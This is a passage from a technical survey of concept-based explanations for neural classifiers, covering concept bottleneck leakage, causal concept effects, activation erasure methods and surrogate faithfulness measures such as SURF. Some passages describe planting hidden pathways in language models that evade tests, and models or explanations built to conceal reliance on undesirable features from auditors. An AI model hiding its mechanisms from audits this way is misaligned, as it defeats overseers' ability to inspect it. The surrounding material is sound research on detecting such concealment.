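Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual concept loss cannot prevent leakage. The loss requires a score to predict its concept, but does not limit what other information the score contains. In the curlew example, 0.95 and 0.85 both predict a curved beak well, so the difference between them can carry other information. A narrow layer does not prevent this, because even a single real number can hold a great deal of information.

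Their minimal version adds a penalty for each concept score:

I(score; x | c)

Training penalises the information that a concept's score gives about the image beyond the concept's true label. This information is zero if the score depends only on the label. Since the exact value is hard to calculate, training compares the distribution of scores for each image with a distribution that depends only on the label, and penalises the difference. Curlews and ibises have the same label for "curved beak", so the penalty pulls their scores together until f can no longer tell them apart.

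This penalty addresses the cause of leakage directly and applies to both joint and sequential training. But if it worked perfectly, it would also remove legitimate detail. A slightly curved beak and a strongly curved one would get the same score if both were labeled 1, and so would a clearly visible beak and one half hidden by a branch. If the concept list is incomplete, the model would also lose the accuracy that came from leakage.

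*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related penalty on the information that the whole concept layer contains about the image, while preserving its information about the class. This should remove details irrelevant to both the concepts and the class. It is less clear that it would remove leakage about the class, because the objective preserves information that distinguishes one class from another, such as a curlew from an ibis.

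### CREAM and its side channel

Another response is to let the extra information through by a separate route, so that users can see how much the model depends on it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does this with a design called CREAM, which also restricts which concepts can affect which classes.

The designer draws a graph of permitted connections. For pictures of clothing, "tops" may affect the classes "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt", while "shoes" may not. CREAM removes all other connections between concepts and classes from the network. It can also restrict how concepts affect one another and make some mutually exclusive, so that a picture can't get a high score for both "clothes" and "goods".

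The optional side channel goes from the image to the classes, bypassing the concepts. It supplies one number per class, which f combines with the concept scores. To keep the network from relying on the side channel for everything, Kalampalikis and colleagues switch the entire channel off at random during training, typically in 80% of cases. The class predictor then has to learn to predict as well as it can from the concepts alone.

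They tested the design on FashionMNIST, small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with eight concepts that do not determine the class. They also tested it on CUB, where the usual 112 concepts do determine the class. The table shows class accuracy.

| Model | Clothing, incomplete concepts | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 92.7% | 74.9% |
| Linear function of the true concept labels | 60.0% | 100% |
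| Ordinary bottleneck | 91.2% | 73.8% |
| CREAM without the side channel | 57.1% | 71.1% |
| CREAM with the side channel | 92.4% | 72.9% |

Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concept labels. The ordinary bottleneck exceeds this limit by 31 percentage points on the clothing data. Its accuracy fell to about 60% as the researchers replaced its concept scores with the true labels. CREAM without the side channel stays below the limit, so its leakage is zero by this definition.

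They then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. Measured leakage was zero in every version that kept the restrictions between concepts and classes. Without those restrictions, it was about 8 points if some concepts were mutually exclusive and 30 points if none were. Many of the ordinary bottleneck's gains must therefore have come from classes using the scores of concepts that should have been irrelevant to them.

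However, the definition misses some leakage. A model could lose accuracy through poor concept predictions and regain some of it through leakage without exceeding the limit. On CUB the limit is 100%, so this measure cannot detect leakage there. The graph also restricts where a score is used, but not what information it contains. If several classes depend only on "tops", the model could still use small differences in that score to distinguish a shirt from a pullover.

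To measure how much a model relies on its concepts, Kalampalikis and colleagues define concept channel importance:

CCI = φ_concepts / (φ_concepts + φ_side)

Each φ is the amount by which one route improves the class predictions, averaged over the cases where the other route is and isn't available. They recommend keeping CCI above 0.5. When they removed groups of concepts on CUB, accuracy hardly changed until more than 55% were gone. When training switched off the side channel 80% of the time, CCI stayed above 0.5 with only about a tenth of the concepts left. When training switched it off 10% of the time, CCI fell below 0.5 after they had removed about 40% of the concepts.

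On the clothing data, the side channel seems to work as its designers intended. Its output varies a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts cannot identify, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they can. The explanation for a shirt is therefore partial, because the concepts only narrow the choice to tops and unnamed information from the side channel identifies the shirt. It is still more faithful than an explanation that relies on a "tops" score with the class hidden in it.

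CCI is an average over many images, so a model with a value above 0.5 may still rely almost entirely on the side channel to classify a particular shirt. CCI also doesn't measure whether the concept scores mean what their names suggest. If other information leaked into those scores, it would be counted as part of the concepts' contribution and raise CCI.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Complete concept lists are rare, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that has to recognise reptiles will be less accurate without leakage if its list lacks "scales". When Espinosa Zarlenga trained bottlenecks on CUB with fewer and fewer concepts, designs that limit leakage about the class, such as independent training, lost the most accuracy. Generating concepts automatically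 from text doesn't fully solve the problem, since models built that way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when an expert corrects its concepts. To encourage this, he recommends training the model to predict the class well both from the true concept values and from its own predictions of them. In an ordinary bottleneck, with one number per concept, replacing every score with its true label erases all the leaked information. Benign leakage therefore requires another place to hold that information, such as a side channel or a longer list of numbers for each concept.

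This is a good argument about accuracy and working with experts. A radiologist may reasonably prefer a model that grades more X-rays correctly and can be corrected, even if the named concepts only partly determine its grades.

The defence of leakage is less convincing about explanation. Critics say that leakage prevents users from reconstructing the model's reasoning from its concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But concepts that are insufficient to determine the true class can still fully explain the model's decision. In the artificial dataset with a missing third concept, a class predictor that receives only the true labels of the other two is wrong a quarter of the time. Anyone who knows those labels and the rule it has learned can still reproduce every prediction, including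 the mistakes. With leakage, the model is right more often, but part of its decision depends on information that the concept names do not describe.

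## Testing faithfulness by changing or removing a concept

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier uses a concept is to change the concept and see whether the output changes. An analyst can edit the image, which requires a way to alter only that concept, or edit the activations at some layer, which requires knowing how the classifier represents the concept.

### Changing the image

Two photographs of the same wolf, one with snow and one without, would show whether snow matters to a classifier, provided that nothing else differs. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this comparison into a measure:

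CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

In this formula, f is the whole classifier, f(I) is its output for image I (such as the probability of "wolf"), and E is the average over images. The expression do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the image and changing nothing else.

Without the "do", the formula compares images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't. For the hypothetical classifier that recognises wolves by their ears, that difference is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, because most of the wolves stand in snow. The causal concept effect of snow is 0, since adding or removing snow never changes the label. Calculating this effect requires only images and the classifier's outputs, so it also works for a classifier whose layers outsiders can't inspect.

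Goyal and colleagues tested the measure on images where they controlled the concept. In one dataset, each image showed a single bar, the classes were "horizontal" and "vertical", and the concept was the bar's colour. They could redraw any bar in the other colour, so they knew the true effect of changing it. In another dataset, they pasted a cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. The percentages in the table show how often the concept occurred in each class.

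| Concept and its frequency in the two classes | True effect | Two generated images | Real image and generated copy | Difference without "do" | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red bar, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Pasted object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
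| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the classifier ignored colour completely, but colour got a TCAV score of 0.76. The comparison makes TCAV look slightly worse than it is, because its neutral value is about 0.5, not 0, but a score of 0.76 still wrongly indicates that the classifier uses colour.

The third and fourth columns show estimates for cases where nobody can redraw the image. Goyal and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces an image from a class, a concept value and a random code. They kept the class and code fixed and switched the concept to produce pairs of images that should differ only in the concept. Comparing the images in each pair gave estimates close to the true effect. Comparing a real image with a generated copy was much less accurate, and estimated the effect of colour as 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39.

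The generator learns from the classifier's training images, so it can also learn their correlations. If cars and bicycles usually occur together, a generator used to add a bicycle may also add a car. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that a made-up concept unrelated to the images has no effect and that the class itself has a large one. On coloured digits, the estimated effect of the made-up concept was 0.003, and that of the class was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. These checks can expose a bad generator, but one that adds cars along with bicycles could pass both.

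An average can also hide effects that cancel out. One example is the earlier activation that is 1 for objects that are red or balls, but not both. If half of the objects are balls, painting everything red lowers the activation for the balls and raises it for the other objects. The causal concept effect is then 0, even though colour affects the activation for every object. Averaging the size of each change, regardless of its direction, would reveal this.

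### Erasing a direction from the activations

Some concepts are hard to edit in the input. Nobody can take the grammar out of a sentence and leave the words as they were. Researchers can instead try to remove the concept from the activations. If v is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the concept, and h is the list of activations, the simplest erasure is a projection:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Projecting out a concept's direction v subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along v. A linear readout that uses v then gives every input the same score. Another linear readout may still detect the concept in what remains, so one projection is often not enough to remove it.

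Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeated the projection. They trained a linear readout for a property, removed the directions it used, trained a new readout on the remaining activations, and continued until a readout could do little better than always giving the most common answer. They then passed the altered activations to the model's output layer. If the model got worse at its task, they concluded that it had used the property.

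They applied this to BERT, an early language model, which had to identify each word in a sentence from the activations at that word's position. In the main experiment, the word was visible in the input. A readout was 85% accurate at predicting whether a word started a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer, but erasing this information slightly improved BERT's accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing coarse word classes, such as noun and verb, reduced it to 61.9%. Across six properties, the readout's accuracy did not predict how much erasing the property changed BERT's accuracy.

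Any large change to the activations might reduce accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues included two controls. The first removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. For coarse word classes, removing 264 random directions reduced accuracy only to 89.7%. The second gave the correct labels for the erased property back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse word classes but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, such as subject and object, so the erasure had removed more than the relations.

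Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activations for that label and for all the others. The second method, from *LEACE* (2023), finds the smallest average change that leaves no linear trace of the property in the data used to fit it. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy in percent, first after the erasure, then after removing the same number of random directions instead.

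| Method | Grammatical relations | Fine word classes | Coarse word classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection, original experiment | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| Repeated projection, new experiment | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the new experiment, repeated projection failed the random-direction control for two of the three properties. It needed 779 directions for grammatical relations and 765 for fine word classes. BERT has only 768 activations per word, so removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing of them. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions and passed the control every time.

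All four rows are consistent with BERT using coarse word classes, but they give different estimates of how much it depends on grammatical relations. Accuracy fell by 87 percentage points in the original experiment and by 7 with LEACE. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on the erasure method, and most of the 87-point drop came from damage to other information.

### Erasing grass from a zebra

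The random-direction control shows whether the choice of directions matters. It does not show that the chosen directions represent the concept they are named after. In the example of stripes and grass, the zebra logit is 3 × stripes and the fitted vector for "grass" is (0.6, 0.8), because many of the grass photographs contained zebras. For an image with activations (1, 1), the part along the vector is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and erasing it gives

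(1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12)

The zebra logit falls from 3 to 0.48, so the analyst wrongly concludes that the classifier uses grass. Erasing the true grass direction, (0, 1), would leave (1, 0) and a logit of 3.

Neither control reveals the mistake. Removing a random direction from this image leaves an average logit of 1.5, so erasing "grass" lowers the logit more than a random edit does and passes the first control. After the erasure, the remaining signal depends only on 0.8 × stripes − 0.6 × grass. If the analyst gives the model the true grass value, a retrained output layer can compute the stripes value and restore the original logit, so "grass" also passes the second control.

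The erasure also makes the classifier depend on grass when it did not before. After the projection, the zebra logit for any image is

1.92 × stripes − 1.44 × grass

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proves that this mixing can happen even when the concept's own activations are enough to detect it perfectly. A readout that maximises the gap between the two sets will also use the task's activations if they help separate the hardest examples.

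The paper tested repeated projection on classifiers that could not have learned to use the concept, because it had the same value in all their training examples. One classifier detected number words, such as "fifteen", and the concept was sentence length. Erasing length to test whether the classifier used it should have made no difference, but accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Accuracy fell sooner when length and number words were more strongly correlated in the data used for the erasure. Partway through one run, changing a sentence's length shifted the output probability by about 25 percentage points, so the erasure had made the classifier depend on length.

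These experiments suggest a better control than random directions. Before trusting an erasure method, an analyst can train a second classifier that cannot use the concept and check that the erasure does not affect that classifier.

Comparing examples within each class makes erasure more precise. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied this as a way to protect patients' privacy. In their chest X-rays, 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They prove that when a concept and a class are associated like this, removing every linear trace of the concept from the whole dataset must either destroy the linear information about the class or leave the concept readable among images of the same class.

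In a faithfulness test, erasing "chest tube" across the whole dataset could therefore make a classifier worse at diagnosing collapsed lungs even if the classifier did not use the tubes. He and colleagues instead calculate the directions separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, and remove only those directions. On the X-rays, this avoided most of the loss in diagnostic performance that LEACE caused. The method requires labels for both the class and the concept. It can still pick up other differences that occur alongside the concept, as can fitting the grass vector to photographs of zebras alone.

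### Swapping concepts in a deepfake detector

When an analyst swaps a concept between images, the new value comes from another image, so the analyst does not have to decide what the concept's absence looks like. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) swapped concepts this way inside a network that labels pictures of faces as real or fake.

They used a method from *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) that finds concepts without labels and gives each one two directions, one for reading the concept from the activations and one for changing it. The two can differ. Suppose a concept raises only the first of two units, while something irrelevant raises both equally. The best readout is the first unit minus the second, because the subtraction cancels the irrelevant part. But moving the activations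 in that direction would also lower the second unit, which the concept never affects. To change the concept alone, an analyst would move only the first unit.

Vanian and colleagues found 16 concepts in one of the detector's later layers. They wrote each image's activations as a base plus an amount of each concept:

activations = base + u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + u₁₆s₁₆

Each s is the direction for changing a concept, and each coefficient u is the amount of that concept at a given place in the image. The first test combined one image's base with another's coefficients and ran the rest of the network on the result. In 87.3% of pairs, the prediction matched that of the image that supplied the coefficients. A second test added or removed concepts in images that the detector had misclassified, which corrected the prediction for 99.8% of them.

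The first figure, 87.3%, is not far above what a crude edit could achieve. About 22% of the test images are real and 78% are fake. If the pairs were random and the detector mostly right, an edit that always produced "fake" would score 78%. A swap with no effect would score 66%, because two images would have the same prediction about that often. The informative pairs are those with different predictions. Even if all the other pairs matched, at least 63% of these must have followed the coefficients, compared with 50% for an edit that always produced "fake", so the swap does seem to transfer something.

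The swap is also a large edit. The layer's activations vary mainly in about 25 directions, and the swap changes 16. A good control would swap the coefficients of 16 random directions chosen from those 25, scaled so that the activations move as far as they do in the concept swap. It would use only pairs with different predictions. If the prediction followed the swapped coefficients nearly as often, the concepts would have no special role. Vanian and colleagues report no such control for the swap. Another useful test would be to exchange the bases while keeping the coefficients, since the prediction should stay the same.

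Some of the success is built into the method. Doumanoglou and colleagues train the directions so that the classifier is as uncertain as possible at the base, where every concept is at the threshold between present and absent. This moves evidence for either class out of the base and into the coefficients. Vanian and colleagues also considered the results of both tests when they chose 16 concepts, so the tests were not independent of that choice.

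The 99.8% figure is even weaker evidence, because the researchers knew the correct label and chose edits to push the output towards it. With only two classes, a strong enough push along almost any direction that separates them should change the label. The result shows that the concepts can steer the detector, but not that they caused its mistakes.

A successful swap would not confirm the concepts' names either. Vanian and colleagues named the concepts by looking at the images that activated them most strongly and measuring their overlap with parts of the face. The concept they call "fake-forehead" was active in 99.9% of the real test images, and "real-skin" was active in every fake. Someone would have to add a particular cue, such as an artefact around the mouth, to real photographs or remove it from fakes to find out whether the detector uses it.

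### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests too unreliable to use, and prefer to measure faithfulness with a surrogate. One of their objections is that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Existing methods paint the relevant pixels grey, fill them in from the surroundings, or set a concept's score or the associated weights to zero. None of these changes is guaranteed to make the concept absent, and each may affect other concepts. Averaging the output over all the concept's plausible values would be more accurate, but it takes a lot of computation.

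LEACE partly answers this objection. It leaves the average activations unchanged and makes the smallest change that meets its criterion for removal, so the analyst does not have to treat zero as neutral. According to *MidSteer* (2026), a plain projection is equivalent to LEACE only when the activations have zero mean, equal variance and no correlation with one another, which is rarely true of a real layer. But LEACE can remove only what the labelled examples associate with the concept. If many of the grass photographs contain zebras, it will also remove stripes.

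Kumar and Ahuja also object that the altered activations may be unlike any the classifier has encountered, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. In the zebra example, erasure gave the grass unit a value of −0.12. Many networks have layers that replace negative values with zero, and no photograph could produce that activation in such a layer. Kumar and Ahuja also cite attackers who changed a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features. A deletion test that used such inputs would have missed that reliance.

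Swapping does not avoid this problem, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show with a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that all natural activations for a class lie within a circle of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each coordinate is natural on its own. They also found that three common kinds of activation edit all produced unnatural activations in language models.

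Grant and colleagues reply that unnatural activations are often harmless because the unnatural part doesn't affect the network's output. An edit is harmful when it activates a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, because it can then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. They propose an extra training loss that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones, which reduces the risk but doesn't show whether a given result is sound.

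In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well researchers can detect the harmful case. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally, but some activation edits switched the pathways on. Liu and Chen turned the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

Measuring how far an edit had moved the activations from natural ones was little help. On a task with "he" and "she", the two simplest distance measures were worse than guessing at identifying the edits that had worked through a planted pathway. Those edits were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others. In a better test, Liu and Chen restricted each unit in the later layers to the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared.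 This worked well when individual units in the pathway left their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful edits depended on later units being outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of edit on one task. The researchers had optimised that edit to change the answer without using the directions that normally matter. The objection therefore seems most serious for optimised edits, although the test would have missed pathways in which every unit stayed within its range. These rates may not apply to image classifiers.

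### Which tests each arrangement allows

Anyone who can edit the images can measure a causal concept effect, whatever kind of detector they have. Shared and independent detectors differ in whether they also allow changes inside the classifier.

| Arrangement | Possible change inside the classifier |
|---|---|
| Separate detector | none |
| Readout (probe) | along the readout's direction, or a direction calculated from its scores |
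| Fine-tuned copy | along the gradient of the copy's concept score, which can differ between images |
| Parallel head | in the shared layers; changing the concept output itself has no effect on the class |
| Concept bottleneck | to the concept score itself |

A separate detector is still useful for checking that an edited photograph no longer contains snow and that other concepts have stayed the same.

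A bottleneck makes deletion much simpler. If its scores run from 0 to 1, the analyst can delete a concept by setting its score to 0, which is supposed to mean that the concept is absent. With leakage, however, this may also remove information about the class, and other scores may still carry information about the deleted concept.

Engineers can train such a model to pass the test. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a model that scores facial muscle movements and uses the scores to recognise pain or emotions, described in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*. They gave it a list of the movements that should matter for each class. During training, they set each score to 0 in turn and penalised the model if a listed movement had too little effect or an unlisted one had any. For pain, where an established formula specifies the movements,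 agreement with the formula rose from 0.08 to 0.57. Accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

This training makes the model follow the list, whether or not it is right. On a separate emotion task, Huynh and colleagues also compared the movements the model relied on with those present in the face. With a list learned from data, agreement was 0.24, no better than for a control model. It rose to 0.59 with a list based on an established coding system for facial expressions.

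## Testing faithfulness by rebuilding the classifier's output

An analyst can also test an explanation without changing the image or the activations. The analyst gives a surrogate the explanation and nothing else, and measures how closely it reproduces the classifier's output. Kumar and Ahuja, who prefer this test to deletion, define the error of an explanation as

error = average over inputs x of d(f(g(x)), s(E(x)))

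Here E(x) is the explanation for input x (typically concept scores and their importances), s is the surrogate, and d measures the difference between two outputs. An explanation is completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the classifier's output for every possible input.

The result depends on the choice of s, d and the test inputs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewrites eight existing measures in a common form and argues that the idea of faithfulness leaves such choices open. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) shows that the choice of inputs matters. Its surrogates for single predictions matched the model well on average over a neighbourhood of inputs, but much less well close to the input being explained.

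### Concept-based model extraction

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, built a surrogate from a classifier's own layers. For each concept, they trained a readout at every layer and kept the one with the fewest errors, so different concepts could come from different layers. They then fitted a decision tree or a logistic regression to predict the classifier's label from the concept predictions. They measured success by fidelity, the share of test images on which the surrogate and the classifier give the same label.

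The researchers first tested this on computer-drawn shapes. One network classified the images by shape and another by the combination of shape and size. Both networks classified every image correctly, so the researchers knew which concepts each one needed. With concept labels for only 100 images, the surrogates' fidelity was 100% for the first network and 99.3% for the second. Net2Vec, an older method that uses a single layer, reached 24.5% and 38.3%.

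The CUB bird photographs were harder. The classifier identified 82.7% of the test birds correctly. For comparison, Kazhdan and colleagues included the sequential concept bottleneck that Koh and colleagues had trained on the same photographs.

| Source of the concept scores | Concept F1 | Species accuracy | Agreement with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME's readouts | 86.3% | 70.8% | 74.4% |
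| Net2Vec's readouts | 85.9% | 69.8% | 73.8% |
| Separately trained bottleneck | 92% | 75.7% | 77.5% |

The bottleneck learned from the true species, not from the classifier's outputs, yet it agreed with the classifier slightly more often than the surrogates did. This shows that two models can agree on about three quarters of the images just by being reasonably good at the same task. It does not show that separate detectors are more faithful, because the gap between the bottleneck and CME is about as large as CME's reported margin of 3.1 points, and the bottleneck had concept labels for every training image, while CME had them for 15 images per species.

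The low fidelity may mean that the classifier relies on information outside the 112 concepts, as Kazhdan and colleagues conclude, but poor readouts would also lower fidelity. CME got at least four concepts wrong on a quarter of the test images, whereas a logistic regression on the true concept labels identified the species 96.4% of the time.

### Completeness scores

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, asked how much of a classifier's accuracy would survive if it had only the concept scores to work with. They train a small network to turn the scores back into activations, then run the classifier's remaining layers on the result:

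completeness = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_classifier − A_random)

A_concepts is the best accuracy the concepts can reach this way, A_classifier is the classifier's normal accuracy, and A_random is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means the concepts are enough to keep all the classifier's accuracy.

Completeness is measured for a set of concepts, and removing one concept can greatly reduce it. If a classifier's output is the exclusive-or of ten independent yes-or-no concepts, all ten together have a completeness of 1, but any nine have a completeness of 0. To divide the credit among concepts, Yeh and colleagues' ConceptSHAP method calculates how much each concept adds to the completeness of every possible subset of the others and takes a weighted average.

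A high score shows that the concepts are sufficient to predict the class, but the classifier may still not use them. Take the earlier wolf classifier, which uses only ears and is right 95% of the time. Snow alone distinguishes the wolves from the huskies in 90% of its images. If the layer under study encodes snow, even though the later layers ignore it, the completeness of "snow" is

(0.90 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.89

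The small network can learn to turn a high snow score into the activations for wolf ears, and the classifier's later layers will then output "wolf". *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that for a yes-or-no concept and a two-class classifier, the main term of the score depends only on how strongly the concept is associated with the output. Yeh and colleagues note that their score can measure how well concepts explain a dataset with no classifier involved.

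Their experiment on film reviews gives better evidence that the network uses the concepts. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a network that labelled reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers added phrases typical of a concept to the end of every review, the network's average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 and 0.364 for the two negative concepts, and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 for the two positive ones. However, almost any sentiment classifier would respond to words like "awful".

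Completeness also depends on which output the concepts are meant to explain. In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) extended the completeness score to programs that flag images unlike a classifier's training data. They found that concepts learned for a classifier did not directly explain the program paired with it.

### Perfect agreement, different reasoning

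A surrogate may match the classifier's output in every test yet compute it differently. In the earlier example of stripes and grass, the zebra logit is 3 × stripes. If the two activations are equal in every test photograph, a surrogate that calculates 3 × grass has no error. Its mistake would appear only in photographs that contain a zebra or grass but not both.

*How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that an explanation can match a model perfectly and still mislead people about which features the model uses. This can happen when the explanation leaves out a prohibited feature that the remaining features reveal. For example, a rule that mentions only postcode and surname might perfectly reproduce the decisions of a lending model that uses ethnicity.

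Even when agreement is high, the remaining error may be important. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers. Some matched the networks closely but missed whatever made the networks more accurate than simpler models. In several cases, the surrogate predicted the true values worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### The SURF measure

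Another problem, raised by Kumar and Ahuja, is that a powerful surrogate can make up for a poor explanation. In their tests, the completeness score uses a network with about a million trained weights to turn concept scores back into activations. Nobody reading the explanation could do that calculation. If the surrogate needs it to get from the concepts to the label, a reader can't learn from the explanation how the classifier gets there.

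Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which they presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, uses only a weighted sum. For class i with K concepts, the surrogate's logit is

ŷ_i = α_i1 p_i1 + α_i2 p_i2 + … + α_iK p_iK

where each p is a concept score and each α is the importance that the explanation gives to that concept. The surrogate has no weights of its own to train, so wrong importances lead directly to wrong logits. A weighted sum is a sensible choice for the classifier's final layer because the classifier also computes its logits there as weighted sums, plus a constant.

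SURF has two error measures, both averaged over the test images:

logit error = average over classes of |y_i − ŷ_i|

probability error = ½ × sum over classes of |p_i − p̂_i|

In the second formula, p_i and p̂_i are the class probabilities from the classifier and the surrogate. The probability error is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no class has a nonzero probability in both.

Suppose the classifier's logits for three classes are (4, 1, 0) and the surrogate's are (3, 1, 1). Both have the same top class, so the surrogate would get a perfect score on a measure of agreement. The logit error is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. The classifier's probabilities are about (0.94, 0.05, 0.02) and the surrogate's are about (0.79, 0.11, 0.11), so the probability error is about 0.15. The surrogate is less confident than the classifier and wrongly gives the second and third classes equal probability.

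Neither the probability error nor the logit error is enough alone. Probabilities mostly reflect the top class, so a surrogate can get them nearly right while getting the other logits badly wrong. The logit error, however, can count differences that don't affect the probabilities. If the surrogate's logits were (5, 2, 1), the logit error would rise to 1 even though the probabilities would be exactly right.

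### Randomised explanations

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations they could already rank by faithfulness. Their classifier was a ResNet-50 that sorted photographs into 101 classes. The perfect explanation used the classifier's own output weights. The direction of each class's weight vector served as a concept, and the vector's length as that concept's importance. They next replaced the importances with random numbers, and then randomized the directions too. A good measure should give a worse score at each step.

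The table compares SURF with Yeh and colleagues' completeness measure and with a measure from ICE, another method for finding concepts. Each cell gives the agreement on the top class, then the probability error.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 9.0% / 0.865 | 9.0% / 0.865 | 97.6% / 0.125 |
| ICE | 100% / 0.000 | 100% / 0.000 | 3.3% / 0.882 |
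| SURF | 100% / 0.000 | 97.5% / 0.862 | 1.3% / 0.883 |

Only SURF passes this test. The ICE measure gives a perfect score when the importances are random, because its surrogate never uses them. The completeness measure also ignores importances. When everything is random, its scores for the top class and the probabilities improve greatly, but its average logit error rises from about 2 to 168. A second version, trained to match the logits, scores badly throughout.

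The check somewhat favors SURF over the other measures. SURF's surrogate has the same form as the classifier's final layer, so it was bound to reproduce an explanation made from that layer's weights. The completeness measure's task was also harder than in its original form. For each class, its network had to rebuild all the activations from that class's single concept score, whereas Yeh and colleagues had supplied the scores for all concepts together. Still, the check is strong evidence against relying on top-class agreement. With random importances, SURF's surrogate predicted the right class 97.5% of the time, although its probabilities were almost as wrong as those from a completely random explanation.

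### Seven methods on one layer

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods that discover concepts in a classifier's activations without concept labels. Each method extracted five concepts per class from the classifier's final layer. The results below are for the ResNet-50. The rank correlation measures how closely the surrogate's ranking of the classes matches the classifier's.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Logit error | Probability error | Top-class agreement | Rank correlation |
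|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | a large dictionary of directions, few active at once | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | groups of directions, from segmented images | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | groups of directions | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | non-negative parts of the activations | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | non-negative parts, split further | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
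| ConceptSHAP | directions with high completeness | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | main directions of variation | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

These methods had access to the same activations that the classifier uses for its last step, but their explanations still failed to reproduce its output. Sharing layers with the classifier therefore does not guarantee a faithful explanation. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did about as badly as the random explanations in the earlier check, and CDISCO did worse.

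Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the problem arises partly because most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. The concepts for "horse" may then give meaningless scores on a photograph of a zebra. This would explain why several methods almost always get the top class right but rank the other classes almost at random. An explanation from one of these methods can help a reader understand why the classifier chose "zebra", but not why it preferred "zebra" to "horse".

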